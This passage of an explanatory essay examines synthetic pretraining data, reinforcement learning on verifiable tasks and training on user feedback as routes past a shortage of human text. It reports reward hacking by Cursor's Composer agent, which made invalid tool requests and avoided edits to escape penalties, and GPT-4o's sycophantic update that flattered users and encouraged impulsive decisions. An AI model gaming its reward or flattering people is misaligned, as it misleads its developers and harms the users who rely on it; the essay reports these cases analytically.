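Developers most often make synthetic pretraining text by having a model rephrase a web page, keeping the content but changing its form. A page of rainfall figures might become a table with a question about it, or a word problem with a worked solution. Because the facts come from the page, the model is less likely to make them up. Developers also have models write textbook-like chapters from a list of topics, which depends much more on what the model learned in its own training.

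Kim and colleagues used distillation to turn an ensemble into a single model, but it can also pass on the abilities of one stronger model. Rephrasing a page with a strong model is partly distillation, since the model may add explanations that the page did not have.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares many kinds of rewriting under the same conditions. The team, led from Hugging Face, trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens. In the rewriting experiments, half the tokens came from the best-rated pages of FineWeb and half from rewritten versions of such pages. The team scored each model by its average over twelve tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics.

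| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best-rated FineWeb pages only | 11.82 |
| DCLM, the best human-written web dataset they tried | 13.77 |
| Half FineWeb, half textbook-style passages | 11.81 |
| Half FineWeb, half rewritten like Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half FineWeb, half questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half FineWeb, half tables | 14.83 |
| Half FineWeb, half mathematics problems | 15.31 |

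Most plain rewriting did better than the FineWeb pages alone but worse than DCLM, so choosing better human pages helped more than tidying the prose. Only formats that reorganised the content clearly beat DCLM. Part of that gain may come from these formats' resemblance to the tests, which also consist of questions and include arithmetic problems and tables.

The size of the model that did the rewriting hardly mattered above one billion weights. A model with 6.2 billion weights scored 14.39 when trained on text rewritten by a 270-million-weight model, 16.85 with a one-billion-weight model and 16.69 with a 27-billion-weight one. If rewriting helped mainly by passing on the rewriting model's knowledge, the largest one should have produced a much higher score. The similar scores suggest that most of the benefit comes from putting the content in a more usable form, as one would expect from Finzi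 and colleagues' argument. They also mean that a company that already has the strongest model can benefit from rewriting without a stronger model to do it.

### How much synthetic text to mix in

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained only on rephrased web pages did no better than models trained on ordinary ones. But when the amount of training data was large, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

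Training on textbook-like text alone gave a much higher loss than training on web text, and a mixture with two-thirds textbook-like text was also worse. A mixture with one-third overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues regard the textbook results as largely consistent with the theory of model collapse. They regard the rephrasing results as evidence against its stronger versions, including Dohmatob and colleagues' claim that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse.

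The speed-up of 5 to 10 times probably overstates what a leading company would gain. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text for comparison, so a good filter would have produced some of the same improvement without rephrasing. Niklaus and colleagues started from filtered pages and found smaller benefits for most rephrasing styles.

Kang and colleagues estimated that the best share of rephrased text was about 30%. For pages rewritten as questions and answers, the best share was about 50% in small runs and fell towards 30% as models and datasets grew. Niklaus and colleagues used equal parts of rewritten and original text in their main comparisons, and found that which original text they mixed in substantially affected the results.

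Larger models may benefit less from synthetic text. In Kang and colleagues' projections, it became less attractive as models grew, and larger models tolerated a lower share of it. Both studies covered only one round, in which a finished model wrote text for a new one. Neither tested whether a second or third round of rewriting would help again, so their results don't contradict premise 3, which rules out a long series of gains.

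A developer can also have a model write several versions of each page. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the original pages averaged 1,243 tokens and the rewritten pages averaged 708, so ten versions per page would give 5.7 times as much synthetic text as original. But each version starts from the same facts, so later versions are likely to add less, as later passes over the same text do.

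### What open developers have disclosed

Synthetic text is already a large part of pretraining. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* states that the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it for Arcee AI's Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion weights. If all of that went into training, it made up nearly half of the model's 17 trillion tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4 used about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic pretraining collection of about 10 trillion, according to the technology news site The Next Web.

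Generating text in these quantities takes little compute compared with training a large model. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so a one-billion-weight model could write 8 trillion tokens with 1.6 × 10^22 operations. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its weights for each token. At six operations per active weight per token, training it took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 80 times as many. Reading the source pages would add to the compute needed for rewriting, but the total would still be only a few percent of that used in the training run.

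Trinity Large shows that a big model can train successfully on trillions of synthetic tokens, but nobody has published a model of that size trained the same way without them, so it is unclear how much they helped. Companies still seek out human text. The Next Web reports that some have been buying second-hand books and cutting them up to obtain writing from before 2022, when AI text began to spread.

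### Sutton and Javed's case against synthetic data

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, thinks the turn to synthetic data is "a big mistake". He and his former student Khurram Javed argued this on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, in the summer of 2026. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

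Their argument rests on what they call the big world hypothesis: the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every model of it is an approximation that needs constant correction. Sutton said that any simulation of the world is "microscopic" by comparison, and that "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds." He also objects that somebody has to decide which synthetic data to generate, which brings back the reliance on human judgement that he criticised in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*.

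Finzi and colleagues point out that if a computer could simulate the processes behind natural data precisely enough, synthetic data could in principle replace all of it. Sutton and Javed hypothesise that no simulator will ever come close to that precision. Their case is strong for the physical world and human behaviour, and the data processing inequality supports it, because a model with no new contact with people cannot generate new facts about them.

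Much useful synthetic data does not simulate the real world. A rewritten web page is a clearer version of something a person has already observed. The rules of chess define the game completely, so AlphaZero's simulator left nothing out, and the same holds for a formal proof. The Next Web makes a similar point about mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers.

Sutton and Javed's objection is therefore strongest against using synthetic data to replace experience completely, which few developers are attempting. It is weaker against a mixture of human text, rewritten text and checked answers. Such a mixture can make a model better at reasoning from what people have already recorded, but finding out anything else still requires running experiments or asking people.

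## Practice on tasks that can be checked

When a model practises on verifiable tasks, it writes its own attempts and a computer marks them, so it needs no new human text to imitate. Such practice might keep raising frontier capability, which would contradict premise 3. The case for this is strongest in mathematics, where AI helped to prove several famous conjectures in late 2026, and much weaker for work that takes months to judge or that no computer can mark.

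### One training step

Suppose a model is learning to program. With GRPO, a training step on one task works like this:

1. The software gives the model the task and has it write eight programs. They differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.
2. A checker runs each program on a set of tests. Two programs pass every test and score 1, and the other six score 0.
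3. The software divides each score's distance from the group's average, here 0.25, by the standard deviation of the scores, √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The result is the attempt's advantage: 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73 for each success and −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58 for each failure.
4. The software adjusts the weights to make every token in the two successful programs slightly more likely and every token in the other six slightly less likely, in proportion to the advantages.

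| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success counts for more than a common one. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that training reached a higher final level of performance when groups with identical scores were left out of the calculation. Dropping tasks that the model already solved at least 90% of the time also helped.

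### How much information a score carries

The scores are the only part of this step that the model did not write. When a quarter of attempts succeed, each score carries 0.81 bits, so the eight scores carry about 6.5 bits. By comparison, a 500-word page has about 625 tokens. At a loss of 1.86 nats per token, which the original Chinchilla constants give for a model like Llama 3 70B, each token carries about 2.7 bits that the model could not predict, or about 1,700 bits for the page. Many of those bits encode chance details that no model could learn to predict.

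The gap is even wider for long attempts. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that OpenAI's first reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt and so gained less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. At that length, our eight attempts would take 80,000 tokens to gain 6.5 bits, and the page would carry about 33,000 times as much information per token. Dwarkesh Patel points out on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that each score also carries little information for most of training. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a score carries only 0.08 bits on average because failure is expected.

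In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, asks why reinforcement learning works when each attempt provides so little information. Part of the answer may be that the bits in a score are more valuable because they concern whether an approach works, while most of the bits in a page of text concern the choice of words. A few bits may also be enough to choose among approaches that a model has already learned. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends adding fewer trainable weights for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning, because each attempt provides only about one bit to store.

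### AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaGo had started from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which learned from the rules alone, started with random weights.

AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program plays out possible continuations, using the network to decide which to explore. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. After the game, training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, and its estimate towards the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search better. The search gives AlphaZero a training target for every move, which is much more to learn from than one win or loss per game.

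The same design became stronger than the leading specialised programs in chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). It also examined far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the chess program Stockfish.

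Several features of board games made this possible. A computer can simulate the game perfectly with very little computation. Each position allows only a limited number of moves, and every game ends with a clear result, so even random play sometimes wins. A program that plays against itself also always faces an opponent of its own strength, so the result is always uncertain.

A language model with random weights has none of these advantages. If it chose from 100,000 possible tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10^50 attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason learning from experience alone is not yet practical for language models. Developers have to start from a model pretrained on human text. But that text can be old, so this requirement does not support premise 3, which concerns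 fresh text.

### Does practice create ability or bring it out?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, the gains will end once it is fully reliable. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Imagine a test with two problems, A and B. The base model solves A 30% of the time and B 2% of the time. After training, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

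| Average over the two problems | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 16% | 45% |
| 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the score on a single attempt, but the model can now solve fewer problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Lucky guesses do not explain the result, because for 24 of the 25 hardest problems the base model solved in a set of school mathematics questions, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that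 this kind of training had not taught the models new ways to reason, although learning from a stronger model's solutions could.

For *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), researchers adapted an old computer game about sorting robots and invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen the language in pretraining. A Qwen model with four billion weights solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. Training it on pass-or-fail scores achieved nothing, because every attempt failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, which raised the rate of complete solutions, though it stayed below 1%. After they switched back to pass-or-fail scores, the rate hardly moved for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

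The base model might have found a solution given 10,000 attempts, so the experiment doesn't prove that training created the ability from nothing. But a skill that appears once in 10,000 attempts is of little use. In the paper's other experiments, trained models coped well with harder versions of familiar problems and with new combinations of skills, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

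A little outside help can also enable a model to solve problems it has repeatedly failed. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured which problems each of five models could solve within 256 attempts. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve. On average, this method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A company with the strongest model has no stronger teacher, but it could use solutions written by experts or found by its own model in a much longer search.

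The result also depends on the task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), trained models often solved fewer mathematics problems within 1,024 attempts than their base models did. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training raised the share solved from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also found that one Qwen model used fewer strategies per question after training (2.66 instead of 3.24), yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of items, while 11 of the 16 trained attempts used a much faster search. Some of the new strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than absent, since it made only 16 attempts at each question.

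In chess, researchers can see the probability a model assigns to every legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it moved some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

The gains look more like new ability when a task takes many steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai (2026) found that on tasks that required gathering information in several stages, the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data had the opposite effect, which suggests the model's own exploration made the difference. On simpler tasks, the results matched those of Yue and colleagues.

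*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) investigated the source of such gains by comparing the next steps that a base model and its trained version chose in the same situations. The trained model chose better in only 47% of the programming situations and 43% of those in a game about crossing a frozen lake. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, the figures rose to 67% and 66%. From these faulty starting points, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Reinforcement learning had mainly taught the model to recover from errors. When the researchers allowed only a few steps, most of its advantage disappeared.

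A model can therefore gain an ability by combining steps it could already take. If a base model makes each of 30 decisions correctly half the time, it will get all 30 right about once in a billion attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per decision, it will succeed 21% of the time. Only the trained model can do the job, even if the base model arguably had the ability all along. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced new compound skills only in models that already had the component skills.

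### Where the curves flatten

Khatri and colleagues, working at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) measuring how performance grows with training. This formula fitted their results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount of computation C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling on that share. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model makes 91% of the possible gain by the time C reaches ten times C_mid, and 99% by a hundred times, so most of the later computation adds very little.

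In the longest run, a model with eight billion weights practised on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well. The curve levelled off at a success rate of 64.5% on problems kept out of training.

That ceiling applies only to one model, one method and one set of problems. In earlier experiments, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it. A larger model overtook the eight-billion-weight model with a sixth of the training computation. A developer whose curve has flattened can therefore start a new one, but only after changing something, such as the model or the training method.

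Performance does not always level off within the range that researchers have tested. Cheng and colleagues extended two training runs to nearly twice their original computation. The model that practised only on mathematics kept improving by about the same amount with each doubling of computation, but the one that practised on both mathematics and programming began to level off.

Better pretraining makes later practice more productive. Shen and colleagues pretrained small models on records of human chess games, then had them practise on puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss ended up stronger after the same amount of practice, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. A one-billion-weight language model showed the same pattern in mathematics when the amount of pretraining ranged from 10 to 200 billion tokens. A shortage of good text could therefore hold back reinforcement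 learning as well, though developers can also improve a base model without more text.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, expects returns to fall for another reason. He calculates from OpenAI's published results that a company must increase its reinforcement learning computation 10,000-fold to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much computation when it answers. Companies could easily increase reinforcement learning computation at first because they started with little. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used only 3.75% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. A 27-fold increase would make the two equal, and further growth would then require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind Ord's estimate are thin and that the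 cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Even if Ord is right, his argument implies only that progress will slow, not that it will stall.

### The supply of good tasks

Practice uses up tasks, much as pretraining uses up text. Cheng and colleagues' models went through 48,000 mathematics problems twice in 200 training steps, writing about 1.6 million answers. As a model improves, problems become too easy for it to learn from, so the developer has to keep finding harder ones.

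An agent's task also needs an environment, the software in which the model works. Training a model to manage email might require a mail program, invented accounts and messages, a way to reset everything after each attempt, and a checker to confirm that the right message went to the right person. Companies and academic groups build environments by hand or adapt existing software. Companies rarely publish what they pay for them, but running them also takes a lot of computing power. In Khatri and colleagues' standard runs, 64 of the 80 chips were used only to generate attempts.

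A faulty checker can train a model to produce wrong answers. If the tests for a sorting program use only short lists, a program that fails on long ones still scores 1, and training makes the model more likely to write such programs. Mathematics problems with short answers have a similar weakness, because a lucky guess also scores 1. Every answer in the American contest AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find 64% of the answers within 1,024 attempts.

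Models now write many of the tasks. A model can write problems that it cannot solve, because building a problem from its answer is often easier than solving it, just as multiplying two numbers is easier than factoring their product. Sun and colleagues used this approach for database questions. A model wrote a query, the software ran it to get the correct result, and the model then wrote a question that the query answers.

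*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes agent tasks written by a model. On a sample of 50, the model that wrote them succeeded 12% of the time, and the best commercial model 62%. Faulty tasks may have caused some of the failures. But training on the model-written tasks alone led to substantial gains on other agent tests, where practice on programming and web search had not helped.

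The variety of practice problems can matter more than their number. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026), a Qwen model that practised on 25,000 real programming problems plus model-written ones did better on most programming measures than one that practised on 81,000 real problems. The tasks also don't have to describe the real world. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained on questions generated by fixed rules about fictional worlds got better at combining facts to answer real questions.

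These results weaken premise 3, because developers can produce useful practice without new human writing. People still design the environments, choose the kinds of task and repair the checkers. It is unclear how much of that work models can take over.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics has the most reliable checkers. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer confirms that every step follows from the ones before. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this lets mathematicians trust AI-written proofs, and that each result in Lean's shared library makes later proofs easier.

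Progress during 2026 was very fast. The January entry in the timeline kept by Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, records that a program called AxiomProver had solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a contest for university students. It also lists proofs by people and AI working together of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version appeared on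 25 November, and Rubinstein confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Within days, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both came with Lean versions. Two months earlier, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) had remarked that few theorems in computer science had been formalised, probably because formal proofs are so much longer than human ones. AI has made that length much less of an obstacle.

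No one had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude could not have copied one from its training text. The result is strong evidence that models can help produce knowledge that human writing does not contain. But it does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because Claude had also learned from human mathematics in pretraining and Alpöge guided the approach. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

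People also had to state the problem in a form that a computer could check. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Lean's library. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intend. A model can then try thousands of wrong approaches and waste only computing time. Most fields have no such checker, so success in mathematics is weak evidence of how fast models will improve in those fields.

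### Work that is slow or hard to check

An expert who spent an hour marking each of the 1.6 million answers in Cheng and colleagues' training run would need more than 800 working years. Some work also takes a long time to show results. If a model proposed a business plan, it might take a year to see whether the plan had succeeded, and the outcome would depend partly on luck.

Checking each step could help, but good checks are rare. In the frozen lake task, Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every move, and training with those values helped the model do well even when it had few steps to spare. In a test of software tools, where there was no exact way to score a step, methods that estimated each step's value did about as well as ordinary GRPO.

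Developers could avoid the problem if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work. Sometimes they do, as the experiment with fictional worlds showed, but the effect is hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

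In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle might keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. Millidge described a future in which models excel at everything people can turn into a test or an environment, but a lasting gap remains between those tests and environments and real work. He thought this was unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some general improvement. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, expected each new model to catch up with people in some areas while poor judgement and weak self-checking held it back in others.

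When a program can't check the work, a developer can have another model grade it. This is fast and cheap, but the grader will miss some errors. If it scores confident legal advice above correct advice, training will produce more of the confident kind. The developer can instead rely on paid experts or on people who use the model in their own work.

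## Learning from the people who use the model

The person who asked for a model's work can sometimes judge it even when no program can check it. For example, a programmer might delete a bad suggestion, or a lawyer might rewrite a clause. These reactions give developers new human-made data without their having to hire anyone to write it. They could therefore count against premise 3, and also against premise 4 if companies can use them to improve models already on sale. Companies have published real gains from this data, but they are mostly small and mostly in programming.

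### What people leave behind

| Record | What a developer can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | What people want, and sometimes that an answer failed | The user seldom supplies the right answer |
| Rating, or a suggestion accepted or rejected | Whether the user liked the output | At most one bit, with no explanation |
| Correction | What the output should have been | The user may have settled for a quick fix |
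| Log of an agent's work | Which series of actions led to a result the user kept | It is hard to tell which action mattered |

Corrections carry the most information for their length. If a programmer rejects a line of code, the model's developer learns only that the line was unwanted. If the programmer then types 20 tokens of replacement code, a model can learn from every token.

### Cursor's code-completion model

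Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model was handling more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the company wanted the model to stay silent when it was likely to be wrong.

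One option was a separate filter. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had used a small model that looked at 11 features of the situation and blocked suggestions with a low score. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to change Tab itself. Suppose the aim is to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The software can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

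expected reward of showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.15 at p = 40%, which is better than showing nothing, and −0.15 at p = 10%, which is worse. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other parts of the code.

The method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, because their reactions to an older version don't reliably predict how they would react to the new one. Cursor therefore released each new version and collected fresh data before the next training step. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

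The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Fewer rejections make the product less annoying, but most of the measured gain came from the model learning when not to make a suggestion.

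### Cursor's coding agent

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the work is not, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained in March 2026. Their answer was to train on real users as well, in a cycle of about five hours:

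1. The software collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version and converts their responses into rewards.
2. It adjusts all of the model's weights.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including the company's own programming benchmark, CursorBench, to catch anything that got worse.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

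Each cycle needs so much data because users' responses are a noisy measure of quality. Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

These changes are modest, and the model owed its main advance to earlier reinforcement learning. Cursor had built Composer 1.5 from the same pretrained model as its predecessor by scaling up reinforcement learning twentyfold, until post-training used more computation than pretraining had. Nobody has published a comparison of that earlier training and learning from users on the same measure, so their relative value is uncertain.

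Composer also learned ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid tool request, such as a badly formed command. Composer then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid requests as failures.

The other loophole was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. If a good edit earned 1 and a bad one −1, an edit with a 30% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.4, while a question would earn 0. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Giving zero reward for doing nothing had been useful in Tab, where it is often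 right to make no suggestion, but an agent has to act to be useful.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use, because people trying to finish a job will complain, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. This is a good argument when users can see that something is wrong.

### Trillions of tokens in a general model

In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, released a general model they had trained together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording how programmers work and how agents interact with software. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August and that the product is now called Grok Build.

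This is far more use data than Composer's A/B test involved, but its effect is harder to measure because no one has published a version of Grok 4.5 trained without it. In SpaceXAI's own comparison, Grok 4.5 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks but trailed competitors' largest and latest models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Its CursorBench score is unreliable because an old copy of Cursor's code accidentally entered the training data, giving the model an advantage of unknown size.

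Everyday use does not seem to have supplied enough hard problems. Cursor had to make many of the reinforcement learning tasks so hard that even frontier models failed them. Engineers described each problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then built the environment.

Later versions of Grok do not suggest that usage data gave the company a decisive lead. Musk told Cursor's staff in August that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* attributes the model's improvements to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, against 51.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and 37.6% against 57.9% on a test of long tasks in a computer terminal, but it beat Fable 5.1 in electrical engineering and legal work. The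 Cursor data may still have helped SpaceXAI catch up from a weak position.

### Echo: learning from corrections

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Chinese company Tencent, used corrections, which carry more information than acceptances and rejections. The corrections came from users of CodeBuddy, a code-completion product that more than 10,000 Tencent Cloud staff used every day. When the model made a suggestion, the researchers' software recorded the code immediately before and after the user's cursor. As long as both pieces stayed in place, the software treated whatever appeared between them as the user's solution in progress. Once the user moved to another file or changed the surrounding code, it saved the text in between as the final answer.

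People often write far more in one place than a single suggestion should contain, so another model cut each answer down to its next logical piece. A checking step removed faulty code, passwords and personal information. Dong and colleagues then fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to produce the final answer directly. For every ten examples with code, they included about one without any, to train the model when to suggest nothing.

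Over five months the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside Tencent it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had not simply learned the habits of the company's own programmers. The training set stayed at 50,000 examples, and the improvement came from better ways of extracting, filtering and mixing them. The gain is evidence that careful processing helps, but it doesn't show that a growing supply of data would.

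The acceptance rate has the same weakness here as it had for Tab, since a model can raise it by suggesting less. The share of all code that came from the model is a useful check, and it rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. If people wrote the same total amount of code and accepted suggestions kept their average length, the model must have made about a fifth fewer suggestions. But it still contributed more code, so making fewer suggestions cannot explain the whole gain in acceptance.

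Dong and colleagues tested the effect of more data separately, training on 30,000 to 200,000 examples in the programming language Python. Scores generally rose with the amount of data and showed no sign of levelling off. The researchers limited the test because they were short of computing power. They had plenty of examples, since CodeBuddy handled about 2.7 million requests a day, or 273 per user.

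Dong and colleagues measured this improvement with BLEU, which counts how many short sequences of words or symbols a model's output shares with a reference answer. BLEU can score a program that fails because of one wrong symbol above a correct program that uses different variable names. The rising scores show that the model got better at predicting what CodeBuddy's users would write, but not that it could solve harder problems. A model of this size is also far from the frontier. They call their method an "inexhaustible data engine", but a sevenfold increase in data is weak evidence for that claim.

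They also acknowledge that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a temporary compromise. As models improve, the user's version will more often be worse than the model's.

### When users preferred the worse model

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented failure of training a model on user approval. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update involved new post-training that rewarded answers for qualities such as being correct, safe and liked by users. The April version added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

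The new model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

A small shift in the weight given to approval can change which answer scores higher overall. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

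| Weight on correctness and approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With the second set of weights, training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI believes something like this happened, and that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early account, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

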